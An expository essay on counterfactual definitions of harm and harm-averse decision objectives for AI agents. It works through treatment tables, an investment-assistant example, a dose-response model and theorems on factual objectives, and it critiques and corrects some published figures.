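# Counterfactual definitions of harm and harm-averse decisions by AI agents

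## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

On a common view, an action harms someone when it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers have argued for decades over how to define this idea and whether it is right. In 2022, two groups of researchers turned the idea into definitions that an AI agent could apply to its own decisions. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measured harm as the loss a person suffers compared with what she would have had under a default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted an action as harmful when it causes an outcome that falls below a default level of well-being.

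Richens and colleagues start with a medical example. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, whose disease progresses as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors cannot foresee.

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. Out of 100 patients on treatment 1, the drug cures 60, and half of the remaining 40 survive the disease unaided. A hospital that looked only at death rates would have no reason to prefer either drug. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. The paper cites no survey of doctors for this, but the intuition is easy to share, and a definition of harm has to either account for it or explain why it is mistaken.

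The difference appears when we sort the patients by both whether they would survive untreated and whether they would survive with the drug. For treatment 1, the numbers per 100 patients are as follows.

| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live with treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Would die with treatment 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

To calculate the harm of Treatment 2, Richens and colleagues also assume that the allergy is independent of whether the disease would be fatal without treatment, so it is equally common among patients who would survive untreated and those who would die.

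| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live with treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Would die with treatment 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Treatment 1 cures 60 patients, but half of them would have recovered anyway, so it saves 30. It kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40 patients and kills 10 who would have lived, so its net gain is also 30 lives.

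### What a trial can and cannot show

Each cell of these tables pairs two potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a given person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Y₀ is a patient's outcome without treatment, Y₁ is her outcome with treatment 1, and Y₂ is her outcome with treatment 2, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. She has all three potential outcomes before the doctor decides. The decision determines which one actually happens, and the other two are then counterfactual. This notation relies on two assumptions, which Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*: each treatment comes in a single version, and one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome.

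If the outcome is survival or death and the options are treatment or no treatment, there are only four kinds of patient. *What's the Harm?* (2022) describes patients who would live either way or die either way as unaffected, those who would live only if treated as benefiting, and those who would live only if untreated as harmed.

A randomised trial gives the column totals from its untreated group and the row totals from its treated group, but it cannot give the individual cells, because no patient belongs to both groups. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the drug kills k who would otherwise have lived. Then 50 − k live either way, the drug saves 30 + k, and 20 − k die either way. The totals fit any k from 0 to 20. Treatment 1 has k = 0 and treatment 2 has k = 10, but the figure for treatment 2 depends entirely on the independence assumption. If the allergy struck only patients whom the disease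 was going to kill, treatment 2 would have the same table as treatment 1.

*A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) describes the same problem in a real trial of the drug Xigris, which involved 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The death rate among treated patients minus the death rate among untreated patients equals the share of patients the drug would kill minus the share it would save. A drug that saves many patients and kills some can therefore produce the same difference as one that saves fewer and kills none.

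Wu and Wang turn this into a rule for sorting causal questions. An interventional quantity depends only on how outcomes are distributed under each action taken alone, and randomisation is enough to find it. The average treatment effect is interventional, and it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both drugs. A counterfactual quantity depends on what would happen to the same person under two different actions, so finding it requires the joint distribution, given by the cells. The harm rate, the probability that a patient does worse with the treatment than without it, is counterfactual. It is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The corresponding benefit rates are 0.3 and 0.4, and subtracting harm from benefit gives the average effect of 0.3 in each case.

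A harm rate is a population statistic, but *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes it as an average over individuals, each of whom either did worse than she herself would have done otherwise or did not. The trial does not provide this comparison between two outcomes for the same person.

Some statisticians conclude that harm should not depend on the cells. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer a definition based on expected utility, and the two treatments tie under any such definition. Wu and Wang are more open to using counterfactual quantities, but they too warn that these need not improve a decision when the marginal distributions are enough to answer the question.

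### A model that fills in the cells

A model of how the outcomes come about can supply the cells when data cannot. Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that, given the values of certain background factors, determines what happens and what would have happened under any other action. The equations are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the background factors, which vary from patient to patient and which nobody observes directly.

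Their model of the disease has three such factors, independent of one another. Half of all patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The equations then read:

- With no treatment, a patient lives if she is robust.
- With treatment 1, she lives if she is robust or not resistant.
- With treatment 2, she lives if she is not allergic.

Every number in the two tables follows from these assumptions. A patient dies on treatment 1 only if she is both frail and resistant, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Every such patient would also have died untreated. An allergic patient dies on treatment 2, but she would have lived untreated if she is also robust. The probability that a patient is both allergic and robust is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

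In this framework, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Normally, a patient's history or her doctor's habits might determine which drug she gets. An intervention overrides that and sets the treatment directly. The distinction matters because observing doctors' usual choices and their results can mislead. If doctors reserved treatment 1 for patients who looked robust, more than 80% of the people taking it would survive, and the drug would seem more effective than it is because of how the patients were chosen.

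A counterfactual is harder to compute because it concerns a particular patient about whom we already know something. If she took treatment 2 and died, we can infer that she was allergic, but we learn nothing about whether she was robust, so the probability of that stays at one half. If we then change the treatment to none, keep her background factors the same, and run the equations again, she lives with probability 0.5. For a patient who died on treatment 1, the probability that she would have lived untreated is zero, because we can infer that she was frail and resistant, and frail patients die without treatment.

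This procedure doesn't guarantee that the equations are true. Another set of equations, with the allergy concentrated among frail patients, would match the same trial results but give a different answer about the woman who died on treatment 2.

### The comparative account and the but-for test

These calculations are based on a philosophical view called the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018) sets out the standard formulation, which Richens and colleagues adopt: an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Benefit is defined the same way, with "worse off" in place of "better off". Pitcovski's *Explaining Harm* (2022) gives the version with degrees, in which an event is harmful to the extent that she would have been better off without it. A formula has to measure degrees of harm because an agent has to compare harms as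 well as detect them.

The word "overall" matters here. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal that earns her a bonus. The injury harms her in one respect, yet she may be better off on the whole. This distinction does not matter in the two-treatment example, where only survival counts, but it will matter for any agent that deals with pain, money and time together.

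Philosophers often explain "would have been" in terms of possible worlds. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares how the person fares with how she fares in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Deciding which world is closest takes judgement. A structural causal model replaces that decision with a procedure that keeps the background factors fixed, changes the action and recomputes the outcome. Choosing the model's equations still takes judgement, but other people can at least inspect that choice.

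Beckers and colleagues translate the account into this language and split it into three conditions: a person took an action and an outcome followed; a different outcome would have followed if she had taken a specified alternative; and the person affected prefers that other outcome. The third condition concerns value, and the first two together amount to the but-for test of causation, by which an act caused a result if the result would not have happened without the act.

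Lawyers know this test well. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), a law firm's overview of English negligence law, illustrates it with Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee. The casualty department negligently sent home a man with stomach pains and sickness, and he died of arsenic poisoning later that day. The evidence was that prompt treatment would not have saved him, so his widow's claim failed. In the tables, he would be in the cell for people who die either way.

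The probabilistic form of the test is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the result would not have occurred without the act, given that both occurred. Wu and Wang describe it as a formal version of the but-for principle. It is 0 for a death on treatment 1 and 0.1 divided by 0.2, or one half, for a death on treatment 2, which matches the model's figure for the woman above. English courts ask whether, more likely than not, the damage would have been avoided without the breach. If prescribing treatment 2 had been negligent and the family had no evidence beyond these numbers, they would fall just short of that standard, which requires a probability above one half.

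Defining harm by the but-for test has a drawback, which the second table illustrates. Ten patients in a hundred die of the allergy although the disease would have killed them anyway. By the comparative account, the drug did not harm them, even though it killed them. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, counts cases of this sort among five serious objections to the account and argues that it can meet all five. Other philosophers have taken such objections as grounds for rival definitions.

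### Why a machine would need a formula

People can avoid causing harm without a formal definition of it, as a doctor does in avoiding treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues argued in 2022 that automated systems need a formal definition because they have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. The systems they had in mind were driverless cars, military drones and programs that read brain scans. Their premise is weaker for a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing about harm.

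Their examples also support a formula for a reason that does not depend on what the machine understands. A driverless car detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, but he would need up to 10 seconds to react and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, but far less than doing nothing would have. Bob replies that he would have found a way round if the car had alerted him. The facts are simple enough to put in a causal model, but people with a good informal sense of harm still disagree about whether the car harmed him, and someone has to program the car before they settle the question. Regulators face a similar demand for precision. Beckers and colleagues found that the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and stakeholders asked the Commission to define the word.

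The formula has to specify things that ordinary talk leaves vague, and the first is the baseline. A doctor who withholds treatment does no harm if the baseline is no treatment, but if the baseline is treatment 1, she harms the 30 patients in 100 whom it would have saved. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one available action with another. By that measure, each of the two drugs harms 16 patients in 100 relative to the other, because those patients would die on it and live on the other. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which concerns damage by AI agents to whoever deploys them, compares the final state with the state before the agent acted. Every patient who dies on treatment 1 ends up worse off than before, so whether the death counts as harm would depend entirely on the definition's other condition, that one of the agent's actions caused the change.

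That makes the choice of causal test a separate decision. Under the but-for test, treatment 2 did not cause the deaths of the ten patients who would have died of the disease anyway, but it may count as a cause under a test that holds some other facts fixed.

Measuring harm this way requires estimating the probability of each combination of actual and counterfactual outcomes, either by making assumptions or by using data to bound it. It also requires choosing whose causal model to rely on. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI system's own causal model, which may be inaccurate.

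If a death caused counts the same as a death prevented, saving 40 people and killing 10 is as good as saving 30 and killing none, so the agent has no reason to avoid treatment 2. An agent that gives even slightly more weight to the deaths it causes will choose treatment 1.

Treatment 2 saves 40 patients and kills 10 others. Anyone writing a formula that sums over people has to decide whether gains to some can offset losses to others, and whether to count the people harmed or add up their losses.

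## Measuring harm against a default action

The comparative account leaves open what the agent would have done instead of a given action. Richens and colleagues settle this by choosing a default action, such as giving no treatment, and measuring the harm of every other action against it.

Suppose that an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The context covers whatever the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. Let a₀ be the default action, Y₀ the outcome the same person would have under it, and U her utility, a number for how good a result is for her. The counterfactual harm of the action is

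h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y₀ = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. Counterfactual benefit, b, has the same form with the two utilities swapped, so that it counts only gains.

In the earlier example of the patient who died on treatment 2, the default action is no treatment, and the utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The calculation has five steps.

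1. Infer the background factors from what happened. She was allergic, and the probability that she was robust stays at 0.5.
2. Replace treatment 2 with no treatment and leave the background factors alone.
3. Predict the outcome. She lives with probability 0.5.
4. Keep only losses. If she would have lived, she lost 1. If she would have died anyway, she lost nothing.
5. Average over what remains uncertain: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

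This is the harm once the outcome is known. Before choosing an action, an agent needs the expected harm, which is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes.

| | Probability | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, patient lives | 0.8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Treatment 1, patient dies | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2, patient lives | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 2, patient dies | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

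Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. These values equal the harm and benefit rates in the tables of patients because the only possible loss is a life.

The order of the last two steps matters. If we averaged first, the benefit to the forty patients would outweigh the harm to the ten. Treatment 2 would show a gain of 0.3 over no treatment, and we would count no harm.

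### The inputs

The definition needs a causal model, a utility function and a default action. The utility function is that of the person affected, even if the agent has a different objective. It may depend on the action as well as the outcome, since a patient may mind the treatment itself. The default can be a fixed action, a policy that varies with the context, or a random choice among actions. The user can also restrict the comparison to certain causal paths, which gives path-specific harm.

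Richens and colleagues leave all of these choices to the user. They point out that anyone who estimates a treatment effect also has to choose a baseline treatment and, where it matters, which causal paths to include. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the default is arbitrary. But the comparison doesn't extend to the causal model, because a randomised trial can estimate an average treatment effect without one.

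The default action always has zero harm, because comparing it with itself leaves no difference. Richens and colleagues stress that this makes it a baseline and doesn't mean it is harmless. They assume that no unobserved factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome.

### Why benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility

A person's benefit minus her harm equals her utility under the action, u, minus her utility under the default, u₀. If u is larger, her benefit is u − u₀ and her harm is zero. If u₀ is larger, her harm is u₀ − u and her benefit is zero. If u and u₀ are equal, her benefit and harm are both zero.

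Now average over everyone in the same context. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

E[b | a] − E[h | a] = E[U | a] − E[U | a₀]

where E stands for the expected value. This is the harm-benefit theorem. The assumption about unobserved factors enters in the last term: the people who receive a must be no different, on average, in how they would have fared under the default. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients who look robust, the overall survival rate without treatment is the wrong figure to subtract.

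The two treatments fit the theorem: 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal the average effect of 0.3.

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit, because adding the same amount to both leaves the difference between them unchanged.

### Giving harm a greater weight

To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

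V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. An agent with a negative λ would give up utility to do harm.

The theorem shows what λ means. Substituting it into the expected value of V gives

E[V | a] = E[U | a₀] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ)E[h | a].

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent compares actions by their benefit minus (1 + λ) times their harm. It accepts one more unit of harm only if it comes with at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

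Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses treatment 1. The size of λ matters once treatment 2 is better on average. If only 10% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, 90% survive, the expected harm is 0.05 and the expected benefit is 0.45. Treatment 2 then offers 0.15 more benefit and 0.05 more harm than treatment 1. An agent with λ = 2 is indifferent between the drugs, although treatment 2 would save ten more patients in every hundred. Setting λ above 2 means accepting ten more deaths per hundred patients to avoid five deaths from allergy among those who would have lived untreated.

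Maximising V is unusual because V depends on an outcome that never occurs. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends utilities of this kind against the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who in 2023 called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". The paper derives such utilities from axioms about preference and concludes that decisions based on them are coherent. It also argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility function to adopt. This answers the objection that such preferences make no sense, but doesn't help anyone who accepts the preferences and lacks the data to compute h.

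Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection, that ordering treatments by counterfactual harm can be intransitive. This can happen with just three patients and three treatments. The first patient does best on A, then B, then C. The second does best on B, then C, then A, and the third on C, then A, then B. Two of the three patients do worse on B than on A, so A looks less harmful than B. By the same count, B looks less harmful than C, and C less harmful than A.

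The cycle arises because each pair of treatments is compared separately. Measuring every treatment against the same default gives each one a single score, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. But the ranking then depends on which treatment is the default. If A is the default, A harms nobody, C harms one patient and B harms two. If B is the default, B harms nobody and C harms two.

### The investment assistant

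Richens and colleagues use an investment example to separate harm aversion from risk aversion, which are easy to confuse. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant has three options. It can multiply the investment and its return by any factor K from 0 to 20. It can make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain. Or it can cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone, and utility equals money.

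With normal returns, the expected harm follows from a short formula. If the gain over the default has mean m and standard deviation s, then

E[h] = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−m/s) is the probability that the gain is negative. Multiplying the investment by 20 adds 19 times the original return, so m and s are both $1,900. The expected harm is 1,900 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about $158. The other options work the same way.

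| | Mean return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $31 | $51 |

In each row, benefit minus harm equals the change in the mean return from $100, as the theorem requires.

An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. If the market would have cost Alice $100, she now loses $2,000.

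A second agent maximises the mean return minus a weight w times the variance, a standard way to express risk aversion. If it multiplies the investment by K, its score is 100K − 10,000wK². The best factor is K = 1/(200w), provided this is at most 20, which gives a score of 1/(4w). Cancelling scores 80 whatever the weight, so the agent cancels once w passes 1/320, or about 0.0031. At that point the clever trade scores 110 − 31.25 = 78.75, just below 80. At any lower weight, multiplying beats the trade. So the agent does not make the trade at any weight, even though it could only leave Alice better off than her own plan.

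This happens because the agent charges the trade $31.25 for market risk that Alice was running anyway. Richens and colleagues conclude that a factual objective, which scores only the context, the action and the outcome that occurs, cannot distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused regardless. They also prove a general result about such objectives.

The example makes the cancellation look worse than it is. Alice chose to invest, so she prefers the gamble to $80 in hand, which under this scoring rule means a weight below 0.002. An assistant that shared her attitude to risk would never cancel. It would multiply her stake by at least 2.5, and it would still ignore the trade. The agent that cancels is more cautious than its client, and its holding drops from 1.6 times her original stake to nothing when it cancels.

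The third agent maximises the mean return minus λ times the expected harm. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158.3λ and the clever trade scores 110, so the agent switches to the trade when λ reaches 1,890/158.3, or about 11.94. (The published appendix has 11.93.) The exchange rate gives the same answer, since multiplying by 20 brings $12.94 of extra benefit for each extra dollar of harm, and the mean return already subtracts harm once. The agent never chooses a factor in between. Benefit and harm both grow in proportion to K − 1, so if any multiplication is worthwhile, the maximum is best. The agent also never cancels, because cancelling would lower the mean return and cause $51 of expected harm.

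An agent with λ = 10 counts a dollar of harm as heavily as eleven dollars of benefit, but it still multiplies Alice's stake by 20. She would then have a one-in-twenty chance of losing about $1,290 or more, compared with about $64 or more on her own investment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly. If a client dislikes large losses, the agent's utility function has to reflect that, whatever the value of λ.

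Monetary losses, unlike deaths, also vary in size. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the harm rate from the harm value, which is the expected size of the loss. Doubling Alice's stake and multiplying it by 20 both have a harm rate of 16%, because each leaves her worse off exactly when the market return is negative, but the expected losses are $8 and $158 respectively. An agent that limited only the harm rate would treat the two actions as equally harmful.

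### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a model fitted to real trials. The drug is aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and the model comes from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*. They pooled five randomised trials with nearly 1,600 patients who had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. The trials measured improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which rates 30 items from 1 to 7. In the pooled curve, the average advantage over placebo at a dose of a milligrams a day is

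0.937a − 1.156f(a)

where f is a smooth function, a cubic spline, that bends the curve downwards as the dose rises. The advantage peaks at 10.4 points at a dose of 19.3 mg/day. Just over half that dose gives 80% of the effect.

Richens and colleagues let the two coefficients vary at random around their estimates, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and added a noise term for everything else, so that they could get counterfactual outcomes from an average curve. They defined utility as points of improvement and set the default dose to zero. At λ = 0 the best dose is 19.3 mg/day, which has the largest average effect. At λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg/day. They also report that a lower dose can remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the effect by only 2%. With the published parameters, that dose is about 16.3 mg/day. At 17.3 mg/day, the harm falls by about 78% and the effect by 0.9%.

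These large percentages correspond to tiny amounts of harm, although Richens and colleagues infer from them that ignoring harm will often lead to "extreme harm values". The formula from the investment example gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg/day, against an average effect of 10.4 points. An agent must demand 101 points of benefit for each point of harm before its chosen dose moves by 2 mg. The utility function also leaves out side effects, which Crippa and Orsini mention as a reason for preferring a lower dose and which are the usual one.

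A more serious problem is that the variances in the meta-analysis, 0.03 and 0.10, describe how precisely the five trials estimate the average curve, not how much patients differ in their response to the drug. The "harm" in this calculation is therefore closer to the risk that the drug is worse than placebo on average than to the risk that it makes a particular patient worse. Crippa and Orsini also report a covariance of −0.05 between the two coefficients, which means that errors in one tend to offset errors in the other. Richens and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. With the covariance restored, the expected harm at 19.3 mg/day falls below a millionth of a point, and λ = 100 no longer noticeably affects the dose.

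Patients' improvement varied widely within the arms of the five trials, with standard deviations from about 18 to 28.5 points. Almost none of that variation affects the harm figure, because the model assumes that a patient's general noise term is the same at every dose. A patient who would improve by 20 points more than average on placebo would therefore also improve by 20 points more than average on the drug. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels this noise and leaves only the small uncertainty from the coefficients.

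No trial in the set can confirm this, because each patient was in only one arm. Suppose instead that a patient's outcomes at the two doses were unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 24 points. The averages and the spread within each arm would be the same, but the expected harm at 19.3 mg/day would be about 9 points, well over a thousand times the original figure. The advice about the dose would change too, because if the spread is the same at every dose, the expected harm of taking the drug is lowest at the dose with the highest average effect. A harm-averse doctor who prescribes the drug at all should then prescribe 19.3 mg/day.

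## Whether an agent can avoid harm without counterfactuals

The harm penalty depends on outcomes that nobody observes, and in the aripiprazole model one untestable assumption changed it more than a thousandfold. A simpler option is to give the agent a factual objective, which assigns a score J(a, x, y) to each combination of action, context and actual outcome. Nearly all machine learning already uses factual objectives. Examples include expected utility, the rewards in reinforcement learning and the reward models that developers fit to human ratings. Richens and colleagues argue that no factual objective can reliably avoid harm. Several statisticians reply that a factual objective is enough, because they define harm differently.

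A factual objective is enough to avoid harm in an environment that never changes. In the two-treatment example, a death on treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5 and every other result has a harm of 0. A designer who knows this can score survival as 1, a death on treatment 1 as 0 and a death on treatment 2 as −0.5λ. The agent will then choose as a harm-averse agent would. The same method works for any fixed causal model, because harm-penalised utility is then a function of the action, the context and the outcome. The argument therefore depends on what happens when the environment changes and the objective stays the same.

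### Strictly harmful actions

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful, since treatment 1 saves as many patients overall and kills nobody who would have lived. Any harm-averse agent (λ > 0) would reject such an action, so the definition does not depend on how harm-averse an agent should be. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

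Their Theorem 2 is that harm-penalised utility, which is utility minus λ times the harm, is never strictly harmful in any environment for any λ above zero. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm than the one the agent picked, it would have a higher harm-penalised utility, so the agent could not have been maximising.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern factual objectives, and both assume outcome dependence, meaning that for each pair of actions in question, the best outcome under either one is better for the user than the worst outcome under the other. In the medical case, the assumption would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. Her best action would not depend on what the treatments do, so an agent could choose it without learning their effects.

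The theorems also use shifts in the outcome distribution, which are changes to the equation that produces the outcome or to the background factors behind it, with everything else held fixed. By Theorem 3, if the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift makes it strictly harmful to maximise that utility. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective, provided that outcome dependence holds for at least two actions besides the default.

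### Three actions with the same recovery rate

For example, suppose half of all patients recover under the default action, and the same is true of action 1 and action 2. In world A, each patient has the same outcome under action 1 as under the default. Action 2 reverses every outcome, so out of every 100 patients it saves the 50 who would have died and kills the 50 who would have lived. In world B, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

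| | Recover, per 100 | Harmed in world A | Harmed in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Action 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The recovery rates are the only entries in this table that affect a factual objective, so it ranks the actions the same way in both worlds. An agent that has to choose between actions 1 and 2 is strictly harmful in world B if it prefers action 1, and in world A if it prefers action 2. If it is indifferent, then in each world some policy that maximises its objective is strictly harmful.

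The published proof instead starts from an environment in which the outcome under each action is independent of the outcome under the default. With the numbers above, actions 1 and 2 then each harm 25 patients in 100. The proof then changes only the correlation between action 1's outcomes and the default's. Action 1 harms fewer than 25 if the correlation is positive and more than 25 if it is negative. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a factual objective must be wrong in one of them.

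Richens and colleagues emphasise that retraining in the new environment does not help. This is because the data are the same in both worlds, even in a perfect randomised trial. But a harm-averse agent that had to learn its causal model from those data could not tell the worlds apart either. Theorem 2's guarantee applies to an agent that computes harm from the true model, while Theorem 4 is about an agent that has only outcome statistics. Some of the harm-averse agent's advantage therefore comes from knowing the true model, which its objective allows it to use.

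Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is often unavailable, and suggest penalising the largest harm that the statistics allow. In the example, that maximum is 50 patients in 100 for either action, in both worlds. The agent would be cautious about both actions but still have no grounds for choosing between them.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 3 depends on ties in expected utility. An action is strictly harmful only if another action has at least as much expected utility. An agent that maximises the user's utility has already chosen an action with the most, so the other action must have exactly the same amount. The proof creates a tie between the default and the treatment by shifting the outcomes. Only the treatment causes harm, so an agent that might pick either is strictly harmful. An agent that always broke ties in favour of the default would not be strictly harmful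 in this case.

Exact ties are rare, and the definition misses cases that are nearly as bad. Suppose treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients instead of 80%. It would no longer be strictly harmful, but out of every 1,000 patients it would still kill about 100 who would otherwise have lived, and it would save only one more than treatment 1. An agent that maximises survival would choose treatment 2, while an agent with a λ of just over 0.01 would refuse it.

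Other factual objectives can fail in this way even without a tie. Suppose an agent strictly prefers action 1 to action 2 when both have a 50% recovery rate, perhaps because its designers penalised deaths on action 2. If action 2 becomes slightly more effective, the agent still chooses action 1. In world B, that choice leads to a lower recovery rate and more harm than action 2 would. An objective with a penalty designed for one environment can therefore do worse after a shift than plain expected utility.

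The default action is a bigger problem for Theorem 4, which has a counterexample if read literally. An objective that scores 1 for the default action and 0 for any other is factual, and an agent that maximises it always takes the default. The default has zero harm by definition, so no other action can have less, and the objective is therefore never strictly harmful under any shift.

The proof leaves this case out by restricting the agent to two options, neither of which is simply taking the default. If actions 1 and 2 have the same expected harm, the proof compares only those two. If they don't, it replaces the more harmful one with a mixture of that action and the default that has the same expected harm as the other action. Suppose action 1 has an expected harm of 0.3 and action 2 has 0.1. The proof then compares action 2 with taking action 1 a third of the time and the default otherwise,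 which also has an expected harm of 0.1.

The two-treatment example still supports a weaker claim than Theorem 4, and the weaker claim is the one that matters for an agent that is supposed to be useful. In the original environment, for every 100 patients, treatment 2 kills ten who would have lived and treatment 1 kills none. The same survival rates are compatible with an environment in which the two treatments are reversed. A factual objective that leads the agent to treat anyone is strictly harmful in one of these two environments. It can stay harmless in both only if the agent never treats anyone, in which case 30 more patients in every 100 die.

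Neither theorem establishes how likely a harmful shift is. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages a patient's health, appears safe in training and is then deployed at scale. By Theorem 4, there is some shifted environment in which it would choose needlessly harmful treatments, but it doesn't follow that the assistant is likely to encounter one. World B, for instance, requires a drug that kills exactly the patients who would have recovered. The proof needs only a much smaller change in how the outcomes are paired, but a small change produces little extra harm. Anyone deploying the assistant would want to know how often such shifts occur and how much harm they do, which an existence proof cannot establish.

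The paper gives one concrete shift, based on the aripiprazole model. A risk-averse agent picks the dose a that maximises the average improvement minus some weight times the variance. After the shift, each patient's outcome includes an extra term, η(10 − 0.5a), where η is a standard normal variable. Outcomes for untreated patients then vary a great deal, and the extra variation shrinks as the dose rises. Richens and colleagues report that, whatever its weight on variance, the agent now picks a dose that helps less and harms more than 19.3 mg/day, the dose with the best average effect.

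This claim is wrong with the published parameters. The uncertainty about the dose-response curve still grows with the dose, and near 19.3 mg/day it grows faster than the new term shrinks. The agent therefore chooses a lower dose, between about 16.7 and 19.3 mg/day. Its patients improve slightly less on average but suffer less harm. A patient's gain over placebo now includes the term −0.5aη, which is smaller at lower doses, and the expected harm is about 0.56 points at 16.7 mg/day, compared with 0.87 at 19.3. If we restore the covariance that Richens and colleagues set to zero, the example works, but the agent raises the dose by less than 1 mg.

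### The interventionist reply

Theorem 4 is a concern only for those who accept that harm is a comparison between two outcomes for the same person. Dawid and Senn (2023) reject that premise in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They defend standard statistical decision theory, in which a doctor considers only the outcome that occurs, and object to the idea that she should also care about the outcome of a treatment she did not give.

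Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, supply a matching definition. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if

E[U | treatment, features] < E[U | baseline, features]

where the features are whatever the doctor can measure beforehand and use to predict the effect. Everything in this comparison can come from a trial. Neither drug in the two-treatment example does interventionist harm, since each raises survival from 50% to 80%.

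Interventionist harm depends heavily on which features of the patient are known. Suppose doctors could test for the allergy to treatment 2. Allergic patients all die on the drug and half of them live without it, so giving it to them would be an interventionist harm of 0.5. Doctors would test for the allergy and stop prescribing the drug to those patients, without reasoning about individual counterfactuals. Until there is such a test, the definition gives them no reason to prefer treatment 1.

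Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to medical ethics than the counterfactual definition is. In a standard textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose risks, and a doctor meets it by following a standard of due care. When trials show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, either may count as due care. A doctor who prescribes the new one has done nothing wrong, even if it kills some patients whom the old one would have saved. Richens and colleagues assume the opposite about doctors, and neither side has survey evidence to settle the disagreement.

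Their bluntest objection is that if policy-makers optimise a counterfactual utility, then in general "more people will die". This is correct, as we saw in the earlier example where treatment 2 saved 90% of patients. But any objective other than survival can have this effect, including one that gives weight to pain. The objection is convincing only if a death the doctor causes is no worse than a death she fails to prevent, and the two sides disagree about whether that is so.

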